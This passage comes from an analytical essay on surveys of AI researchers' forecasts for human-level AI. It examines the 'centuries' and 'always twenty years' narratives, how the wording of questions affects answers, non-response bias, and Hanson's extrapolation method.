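The last figure matches Kurzweil's memory that a quarter of the experts at Stanford said never, and it comes from some of the most distinguished people in the field. But superintelligence is harder to achieve than human-level AI, and someone could expect machines to match people without ever greatly surpassing them. The 54 people (67.5%) who chose "more than 25 years" gave no upper limit, which was also the problem with "more than 50 years" at Dartmouth. For most of the 80 respondents to have expected superintelligence within a century, at least 35 of those 54 would have had to be thinking of a date before 2116.

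Etzioni read the poll differently, calling anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" in an article for MIT Technology Review. On that reading, 92.5% of the fellows saw no superintelligence in the foreseeable future. According to the article's subtitle, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity", although the poll contained no question about threats. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, then presented the poll as showing what AI experts think of Bostrom's predictions.

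Stuart Russell, who had spent years warning about the dangers of AI, was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom's own data predicted Etzioni's result, since more than half of the most-cited researchers had given dates over 25 years away for a 50% chance of merely human-level AI. When Bostrom did ask about danger, more than half of those researchers gave at least a 15% chance that its effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

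Etzioni replied that the three of them agreed on some important matters, including that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. But Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. It shows that senior researchers didn't expect superintelligence soon and that a quarter didn't expect it ever, but it doesn't show whether they were worried.

### Authors at machine-learning conferences, 2016 to 2022

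In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues ran the first large survey of people doing ordinary machine-learning research. They contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 352 (21%) answered. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) within 45 years, by 2061.

The average estimate was 45 years, but respondents disagreed enormously. Scott Alexander noted on Slate Star Codex that several were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others saw a chance of 20% or less by 2100. He had heard many people say that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. So a false version of the centuries account, about what experts thought at the time, was already circulating in those years.

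In early 2017, Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an article on the news site The Conversation, most of whom were presumably not experts. Respondents gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that computers could do human professions as well as people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. Walsh concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations. The experts were more skeptical than the readers, but their median dates were about two decades later and still within the century.

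*Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts, has an entry for the same year that cites Walsh's paper. According to the entry, half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and 20% didn't expect a 50% chance until 2100 or later. But a median of 2040 doesn't fit Walsh's AI experts, so the 20% figure shouldn't be credited to them without better evidence.

The most distant median forecast of the period comes from 2018, when Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 164 people at three AI conferences. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2074, 56 years after the survey.

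In 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, including some of Grace's co-authors, ran a similar survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and got 524 replies (20%). They dropped 214 people who hadn't answered the forecasting questions (a technical error had left some questions out of part of the sample) and 14 whose answers were unusable, which left 296, or about 11% of the people contacted. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2060.

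Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. As a group, these 49 had originally forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. Three years later, they forecast a 50% chance by 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the group's forecasts were getting earlier shortly before language models became famous.

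Grace and others repeated the 2016 survey between June and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies from about 4,271 authors, or 17%. The survey defined HLMI as it had in 2016. The HLMI question was answered by 461 people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 36.6 years, by 2059. AI Impacts gives the date as 2060 in its later list of surveys.

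### The results side by side

Dates in the table's fourth column are median forecasts for a 50% chance of human-level AI, unless otherwise noted. If a survey has no figure for "never", the last column gives the date for a 90% chance or the best other information about late answers.

| Survey | Who answered | Answers (response rate) | Middle result | Late answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Researchers, students and others at a conference | 123 (unknown) | More than 50 years | 41% "never" |
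| Klein, 2007 | Mostly futurists | 888 (unknown) | 2030 to 2050 | No figure |
| Goertzel and colleagues, 2009 | AGI conference | 21 (unknown) | 2040 (Turing test) | 90% chance by 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Oxford conference | 35 (41%) | 2050 | 2 of 35 "never"; 90% chance by 2150 |
| Barrat and Goertzel, 2011 | AGI conference | 60 (under 30%) | Nearly half before 2030 | Over 10% after 2100 or never |
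| Kruel, 2011–12 | AGI and AI researchers | 37 (unknown) | 2035 | 90% chance by 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups together | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 4% "never" |
| The same, most-cited researchers only | AI researchers | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 90% chance by 2070 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI fellows | 80 (41%) | More than 25 years (superintelligence) | 25% "never" |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine-learning authors | 352 (21%) | 2061 | Some saw a 20% chance or less by 2100 |
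| Walsh, 2017 | AI experts | 200 (unknown) | 2061 | 90% chance by 2109 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | Three AI conferences | 164 (unknown) | 2074 | 90% chance by 2117 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machine-learning authors | 296 used (20% replied) | 2060 | 90% chance by 2119 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machine-learning authors | 461 on HLMI (17% replied) | 2059 or 2060 | 90% chance by 2288 |

The most striking date in the last column is 2288, 266 years after the 2022 survey, when its combined forecast reached 90%. On average, the researchers left a 10% chance that HLMI would take longer than that. Someone could accurately quote 2288 as evidence that AI researchers said "centuries" as recently as 2022, but the same forecast gave even odds of HLMI by about 2060.

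Some of the difference between the 90% dates of 2288 in the 2022 survey and 2119 in the 2019 survey comes from how the answers were combined. In 2022 the team averaged everyone's probabilities, so a few people who thought HLMI very unlikely could keep the average below 90% for a long time. Zhang and colleagues' preferred method gives such people less influence, and they note that it makes the combined curve steeper. The two methods give almost the same 50% date.

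Both teams also fitted each person's answers to a curve that eventually rises to 100%. Such a curve can't represent the view that there is a 30% chance HLMI will never exist, so the fitting turns that doubt into a very late date. Zhang and colleagues warn readers about this problem in interpreting far-future forecasts. The large surveys since 2016 are therefore good evidence about the middle of the field but poor evidence about how many people thought human-level AI impossible. The best figures for that are still 41% at AI@50, 25% in Etzioni's poll and 4% in Müller and Bostrom's. The 41% and 25% figures come from questions about more than human-level performance at work.

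One small poll did yield an estimate of centuries. Around 2012 Robin Hanson asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the past 20 years. About half said 5 to 10% of the way, and almost none said more. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take at least 200 years, which helps explain Hanson's own estimate of two to four centuries. The experts had only described past progress, however, and Hanson's extrapolation assumes that progress never speeds up. Only one of the six who commented on the pace had seen it accelerate. Grace's team included similar questions in 2016 and, at a first look, didn't find such long timelines, though AI Impacts cautions that nobody had analyzed those answers carefully.

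### Enthusiasts, eminent researchers and regions

Enthusiasm for AGI made only a modest difference to the forecasts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents from the AGI conferences and the most-cited researchers were ten years apart on the 50% date and five years apart on the 90% date (2065 against 2070). Their average 50% dates, which give more weight to very late answers, were 2073 and 2072. Because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, it still moved the combined median earlier, to 2040. Without that group, the median would have been between 2048 and 2050.

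Among the machine-learning authors surveyed, the more eminent were no more skeptical than the rest. Grace and colleagues found that neither a respondent's citation count nor the years since they began a PhD predicted the date they gave for HLMI. Brooks, Feigenbaum and Ng were all eminent, but most of the most-cited respondents were less skeptical than they were.

Forecasts differed much more by where respondents had studied. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast of respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia reached 50% after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North American universities. Those from European universities were in between. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Zhang and colleagues also found that timelines were 49% shorter among people who had studied in Asia than among those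 who had studied in North America, but warned that this result would not hold after correcting for the number of factors they had tested.

The regional gap may explain some of what people remember. Someone who mainly knew American researchers in 2016 would have heard later dates than the survey's headline figure. For a typical American-educated respondent, the 50% date was 2092, which is still this century but late enough that HLMI after 2100 was nearly as likely as HLMI before it. Many of them could honestly have said "not in my lifetime", and a listener could have remembered it as "centuries".

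### People who didn't answer

Most people who received these questionnaires didn't answer them, and those who thought the subject silly had an obvious reason not to. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, which is too few to settle the question. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it later.

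Grace and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by paying respondents and leaving the survey's content out of the invitation. They then compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1), but neither trait predicted the dates they gave for HLMI. People who had studied in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents. Correcting for that would make the 2061 forecast earlier, probably by only a year or two. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote about the later surveys, reports that people who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond in 2023.

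These checks can't detect skeptics whose recorded characteristics match everyone else's, but we can calculate how many it would take to form a majority. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people, so a majority is 818. If a fifth of the 352 respondents, about 70 people, believed that HLMI was more than a century away or impossible, then about 750 of the 1,282 non-respondents, or nearly six in ten, would have had to agree. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might not respond for reasons connected with their opinions, and thinks even that is unlikely.

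The same calculation leaves more doubt about Etzioni's poll, because the "never" share was already high. If none of the 113 fellows who didn't answer would have chosen "never", the share among all 193 would be 10%, and if all of them would have, it would be 69%. Both extremes are far-fetched, but the true figure could plausibly be a third or more.

The AI@50 audience, by contrast, had come to hear about AI in general and voted from their seats. Skeptics could give their opinion without opening an email from a stranger or spending fifteen minutes on a question they didn't take seriously. That may be another reason why so many people there answered "never", and questionnaires about the future of AI could have missed some of the people who would have given that answer.

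## The case that experts always said about twenty years

The other popular story about AI experts is that they have promised human-level AI within a generation ever since the 1950s, and move the date back whenever it gets close. The story is based on real quotations, mostly from a few of the field's founders.

### The founders' predictions

The most famous twenty-year prediction comes from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* attributes the quote to a 1965 book, while Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1985 or 1980.

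Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. This only partly excuses the prediction, because comparative advantage concerns who does which job most economically, and people can have one even over machines that could do everything. Simon's machines might not have qualified as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people at every task, but he did say they would be capable of any human work.

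In a November 1970 article in Life magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" "in from three to eight years". Darrach wrote that Minsky's colleagues thought 15 years more likely. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied having made the prediction and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he still called the quotation "made up".

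The rest of Darrach's article contains errors that make the denial easier to believe. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But the twenty-year story doesn't depend on the disputed quotation, because Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

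The mathematician I. J. Good fits the twenty-year story best. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted an explosion in machine intelligence in 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far smarter than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central guesses were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead.

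Other founders are harder to classify. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, told a reporter in 1977 that it needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range that could support either story. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser adds that most early AI publications don't predict a date.

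The word "always" is also wrong. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early promises had failed. The best-known collection of published forecasts has only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI generated plenty of excitement in the early 1980s, but mainly over expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow job.

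### Michie's survey of computer scientists

Michie's 1972 survey, the only known survey on the question from before 2005, shows that the famous quotations represented the field poorly even then. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build "computing systems exhibiting intelligence at [the] adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years.

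Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, with none between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts points out that someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50, so the true median could have been earlier than 2022. Respondents also didn't state how confident they were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll or only reported it. Still, even allowing for rounding, the 42% who chose more than 50 years did not expect AI within twenty years.

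Published predictions from the same era were much more optimistic. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts six public statements from before 1980, all with horizons shorter than the whole collection's median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each statement would have had about an even chance of falling below that median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been about 1 in 64. The founders who published dates were unusually optimistic, and Michie's respondents outnumbered them about ten to one.

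### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study is the main statistical evidence for the claim that experts always said AI was about twenty years away. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had searched the literature for predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong reduced each of the 95 usable predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median date from a group of experts. If a prediction was for only partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged.

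Armstrong had to guess what some predictions meant. "Within thirty years" could mean in about thirty years, or at any time between now and then, in which case the midpoint is only 15 years away. Taking the midpoint could likewise turn "within forty years" into a prediction of 20 years. Some of the apparent preference for 15 to 25 years may therefore come from how Armstrong read vague statements.

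Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labeled as expert, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. So were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). No other period of similar length was as common, but about two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range, and three were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala called the result "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range.

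Armstrong and Sotala went further and concluded from the similarity between the two groups that no one is an expert on when AI will arrive. That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Experts who used a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on experts could be counted as experts. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

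Armstrong then redid the analysis, sorting people by their actual field. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% for more than 75 years. Among other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%, a difference of about one prediction, since that group made only about two dozen. The 23% may be slightly too high, because a prediction that AI would exist by some distant year was recorded as that year even if the speaker expected it sooner. But even among the other AI researchers who had published predictions, forecasts of about twenty years were hardly more common than forecasts of most of a century or longer.

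Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like all the others, and inferred that newer predictions probably shared their flaws. AI Impacts found a problem with this reasoning. Suppose people in 1990 had been equally divided between 20, 50 and 100 years. By 2012 only the 20-year predictions would have failed, so anyone looking through the failures would think that everybody had said 20 years. People's memories of past forecasts may be skewed in the same way, because the long ones haven't had time to fail.

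### Who publishes a date

According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, Grace and others at AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years. After these removals and a few additions, the database had 65 predictions, down from 95. The median date by Armstrong's method stayed at 2030, so the duplicates hadn't made the typical prediction look earlier than it was.

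The forecasters in the cleaned dataset were still not representative. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions to three groups: five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people Kruel interviewed. The original collectors worked for an institute with ties to the last two groups, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with different contacts would have found different predictions.

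AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published or recorded. People who expect AI in a decade worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, so they write about it more. People who collect predictions can also miss one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would. The database of predictions included Kurzweil's side but not Kapor's.

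AI Impacts compared published statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that these effects make the median date less than a decade too early. That estimate is very rough, and the comparison can't detect a bias that surveys share. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter AI, especially AGI research, and that this could shift forecasts by decades. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, also from AI Impacts, allows that AGI researchers may instead give early dates because they are close enough to the work to see what is coming.

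### Platt's law

A variant of the twenty-year story, called Platt's law, puts AI thirty years away. It began as a remark about AI enthusiasts. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted smarter-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but acknowledged that Charles Platt had noticed enthusiasts making such claims for the past thirty years. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) stated it as a law about "any AI forecast" and used it against a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, 32 years ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander called this argument "kind of a low blow" and noted that the law isn't exact.

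Alexander later explained in Asterisk why thirty years is a convenient answer. It is far enough away that nobody asks which current research will produce advanced AI. It also falls within the listeners' lifetimes, but probably after the forecaster has retired.

The cleaned-up database fits the law fairly well. Its median horizon is 30 years, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation (0.13) between when people made a prediction and how far ahead the predicted date was. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this is a weak test. The surveys are a better one. In the table, each horizon is the number of years from the survey to the group's median date.

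| Survey | Respondents | What they forecast | Median date | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| 2011 | Oxford conference | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 | 28 to 38 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning authors | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
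| 2018 | Three AI conferences | Human-level AI | 2074 | 56 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning authors | Doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning authors | HLMI | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | Machine-learning authors | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, for non-physical work only | 2050 | 24 |

The horizon ranges from 24 to 56 years, though some of that variation comes from different definitions. The three HLMI surveys use the same definition. Researchers' forecast was 2061 in 2016, barely changed by 2022, and then moved more than a decade earlier in a single year. Under Platt's law, it would have moved later, to about 2067, by 2022.

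The 2023 and 2026 horizons measure different things, so the match between them is not clear evidence of Platt's law. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional forecast must therefore reach 62.5%. It reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it would pass 62.5% in about 2057, which is 31 years away. This conversion is rough, and the panel's target is easier because it leaves out physical work, which makes its date earlier.

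Some forecasts did slip. The 2016 and 2022 surveys included the same 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay, and Alexander calculated that the typical predicted date slipped by three years over those six years, half as much as Platt's law implies. Among the small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019, forecasts slipped by 14 years in three years, even faster than the law implies.

Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. Someone who thinks it depends on an unpredictable breakthrough, with a 2.3% chance of happening in any given year, should always give it a 50% chance of arriving within the next thirty years. But keeping the 2.3% estimate after decades of visible progress would be hard to defend.

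### Why both stories have quotations to support them

Typical opinion in the surveys from before 2023 fits neither the twenty-year story nor the centuries story well. The medians closest to twenty years came from groups with many futurists or AGI researchers, such as Kruel's interviewees.

Even within the cleaned-up database, the predictions depend heavily on who is speaking. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2030 among futurists, 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among everyone else. Each group has only 6 to 16 people, but the order is what one would expect. Someone who collects quotations only from futurists and founders will find plenty of twenty-year promises but miss the talk of centuries in eminent researchers' replies to Bostrom.

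People with ordinary views are the least likely to appear in either collection. AI Impacts notes that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, so very early and very late dates should both be published more often. A researcher in 2015 who thought human-level AI would probably arrive around 2055, for example, held an ordinary view and so had less reason to publish it.

The early promises may also have helped produce the later dismissals. In 1984, a panel of senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter". The moderator, Drew McDermott, urged colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". In 1983, Feigenbaum had co-written a book that described the founders' faith that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Three decades later, he told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away".

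## Whether the wording of the question turned decades into centuries

The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors produced very different dates for two similarTquestions. Grace and colleagues are best known for its forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years. About a quarter of the respondents instead answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance only after 122 years, in 2138. When Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022, the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. Anyone who quotes only the FAOL dates can truthfully say that AI researchers recently put the automation of all jobs more than a century away. Neither 122 nor 142 years amounts to "centuries", but no other large survey has a 50% date nearly as distant.

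### Every task or every occupation

The HLMI question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the FAOL question was about machines that could do the same for every occupation. Respondents to both were told to ignore any advantage that comes just from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The team randomly assigned people to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions, and the gap must come mainly from the questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 259 people answered about HLMI and 97 about FAOL in 2016. In 2022 the numbers were 461 and 202. The 2016 FAOL group was small, but the gap appeared again in 2022 and was still 69 years in 2023.

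Respondents also put FAOL 77 years after HLMI, when it should arrive before HLMI or at about the same time. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or arguably one big task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers before any statistical processing. Of the people who received each question, half named years and half gave probabilities.

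| Milestone | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Automating a job the respondent expected to be among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
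| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

Some of these answers can't be reconciled. HLMI would have to be able to do AI research, yet respondents expected machines to take over that job later than they expected HLMI. They also gave an earlier 50% date for automating all jobs (90 years) than for automating one of the last jobs (100 years). The same people answered those last two questions, one right after the other. If each person had been consistent, the median for all jobs could not have been earlier, so some people contradicted themselves unless skipped answers account for the difference.

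### Explanations for the gap

In *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee finds none of the possible explanations completely satisfactory. The author's best guess is that people imagine a "task" as something narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities that are harder to hand over. Respondents gave much earlier dates for most single tasks than for the harder jobs. The median date for a 50% chance was 5.5 years away for folding laundry and 30 years away for surgery. If this explanation is right, the two groups gave dates for different achievements and didn't really disagree.

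But this can't be the whole explanation, because the definition of HLMI says *every* task, and some of the narrow tasks had late dates too. The median 50% date for proving publishable mathematical theorems was 50 years away, ten years later than for HLMI. Another version of the explanation is that people took "tasks" to be purely mental and "occupations" to include physical work. That implies that machines able to do all our thinking would still need more than fifty years to match us at manual work. It also fails to explain the late date for AI researchers, who do very little manual work.

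Another explanation is the list of jobs that came before the FAOL question. In the questionnaire reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, FAOL respondents first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. The question about all occupations came next. HLMI respondents gave their dates right after reading a definition. The 2022 questionnaire has the same order.

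This explanation fits the answers of people who named years. Their median for AI researchers was only ten years later than their median for HLMI, and the very distant dates appeared once they had to think of a very hard job. It fits the other half, who gave probabilities, less well. They gave AI researchers a 1% chance of being automatable within 20 years, compared with 10% for HLMI, which means much of their gap was there before anyone had thought of a hardest job. Even if the list did cause the gap, the HLMI date isn't necessarily better, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job they can think of may have a clearer idea of what "all" involves.

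The former employee also suggests that HLMI respondents may have been thinking of the easy example tasks they had just estimated dates for. That doesn't explain the 2016 or 2022 answers, because the HLMI question was in the first of the questionnaire's seven parts and the example tasks were in the fifth.

Two other differences probably matter less. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could have allowed for a catastrophe. The former employee doubts that most respondents read the wording that closely. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and predicted when employers would actually replace everyone.

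In Asterisk, Scott Alexander argues that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them with the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Many of the experts had built vision programs or robot arms and might never have considered when machines would do everything. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, which supports his argument. This explains why wording could matter so much, but not why the word "occupations" led to later dates than "tasks". Explaining that still requires the job list or the narrow reading of "task". Asking the same people both questions, as the former employee suggests, would help to separate these explanations.

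Readers have mostly seen the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, warned that the new headline forecast was "biasedly not including" the answers about FAOL. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

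### Naming a year or naming a probability

Answers to all the questions about dates also depended on whether people were asked for years or probabilities. One of the milestones in 2016 was sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes. People asked for years gave a median of 4.5 years for a 50% chance and 6.5 years for a 90% chance. People asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 50% that AI would manage it within 10 years.

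The same thing happened with HLMI. The median respondent who named years gave 40 years for a 50% chance, but the median respondent who named probabilities gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. (The published paper describes the set periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, but the questionnaire has 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. AI Impacts attributes the 40 to a typo.) After adjusting for region, seniority and other traits, Grace and colleagues found that people who named years gave HLMI horizons about 30% shorter. The difference was larger in 2023, when the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities.

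Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the team averages the two. One plausible reason for the difference is that asking for a year suggests that such a year exists, while someone asked for a probability can type 0%. Müller and Bostrom, like several earlier survey teams, asked only for years, so the fairest 2016 figure to compare with theirs is the 40-year median. That gives a date of 2056 or 2057, about five years before the headline date.

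The two framing effects add up. The roughly 50 people in the 2016 survey who gave probabilities for FAOL came closer than any other group to saying "centuries or never". At least half of them saw a chance of 3% or less that machines could do every job by 2066. But they didn't name a date, because the question stopped at 50 years. The 2138 forecast depends partly on extending their answers far past that point.

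### Robin Hanson's division

Hanson used a third approach in *AI Progress Estimate*, and it did produce dates centuries away. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to an AI conference and considered how much had changed. He guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

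If a field covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, of which 180 remain. If it covers 5%, it takes 400 years, of which 380 remain. Hanson concluded that if the pace stayed the same, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and possibly "a great many centuries".

The researchers gave only percentages, which Hanson converted into centuries by division. Someone who said 5% could still have expected human-level AI in fifty years, so it would be wrong to count them among the experts who said AI was centuries away.

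Hanson kept asking people until 2017, and their answers varied widely. Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way, which implies at least another 1,980 years. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, which implies another 80 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates that the median answer puts human-level AI in 2392, 372 years after 2020, which is the date that a 5% answer from 2012 implies.

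Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, considered why this method gave centuries when direct questions gave thirty or forty years. People tend to be too optimistic when they estimate directly how long a project will take, and extrapolating from past progress can correct for that. If this bias explains the gap, Hanson's dates would be more reliable. But Hanson had asked only a handful of people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own views. Grace also suggested that researchers might have reasons to expect faster progress, or might expect progress in a few fast-moving subfields to be enough for advanced AI.

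The 2016 survey allowed a better test. The team asked some respondents how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Using 107 of these answers, AI Impacts calculated a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. People who had named a year for HLMI directly in 2016 gave a median of 40 years, which is also 2056. Among those who described machine learning or deep learning as a whole, the median was 32 years.

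The respondents most like Hanson's had been in their area for at least twenty years. Their median was 142 years, but there were only eight of them. The median was 86 years for the 38 people with at least ten years' experience and 24 years for the 69 with less.

The pattern would appear even if everyone were right about the past, as long as progress had sped up. It need not mean that veterans have learned to be humble or that newcomers are easily impressed. Suppose that between 1996 and 2011 a field covered 4% of the distance, and by 2016 it had covered another 16%. Someone who started in 1996 has seen 20% in 20 years, which implies 80 more years. Someone who started in 2011 has seen the field cover a sixth of the remaining distance in five years, which implies 25 more. The estimates differ because the veteran's average includes the slow years before 2011.

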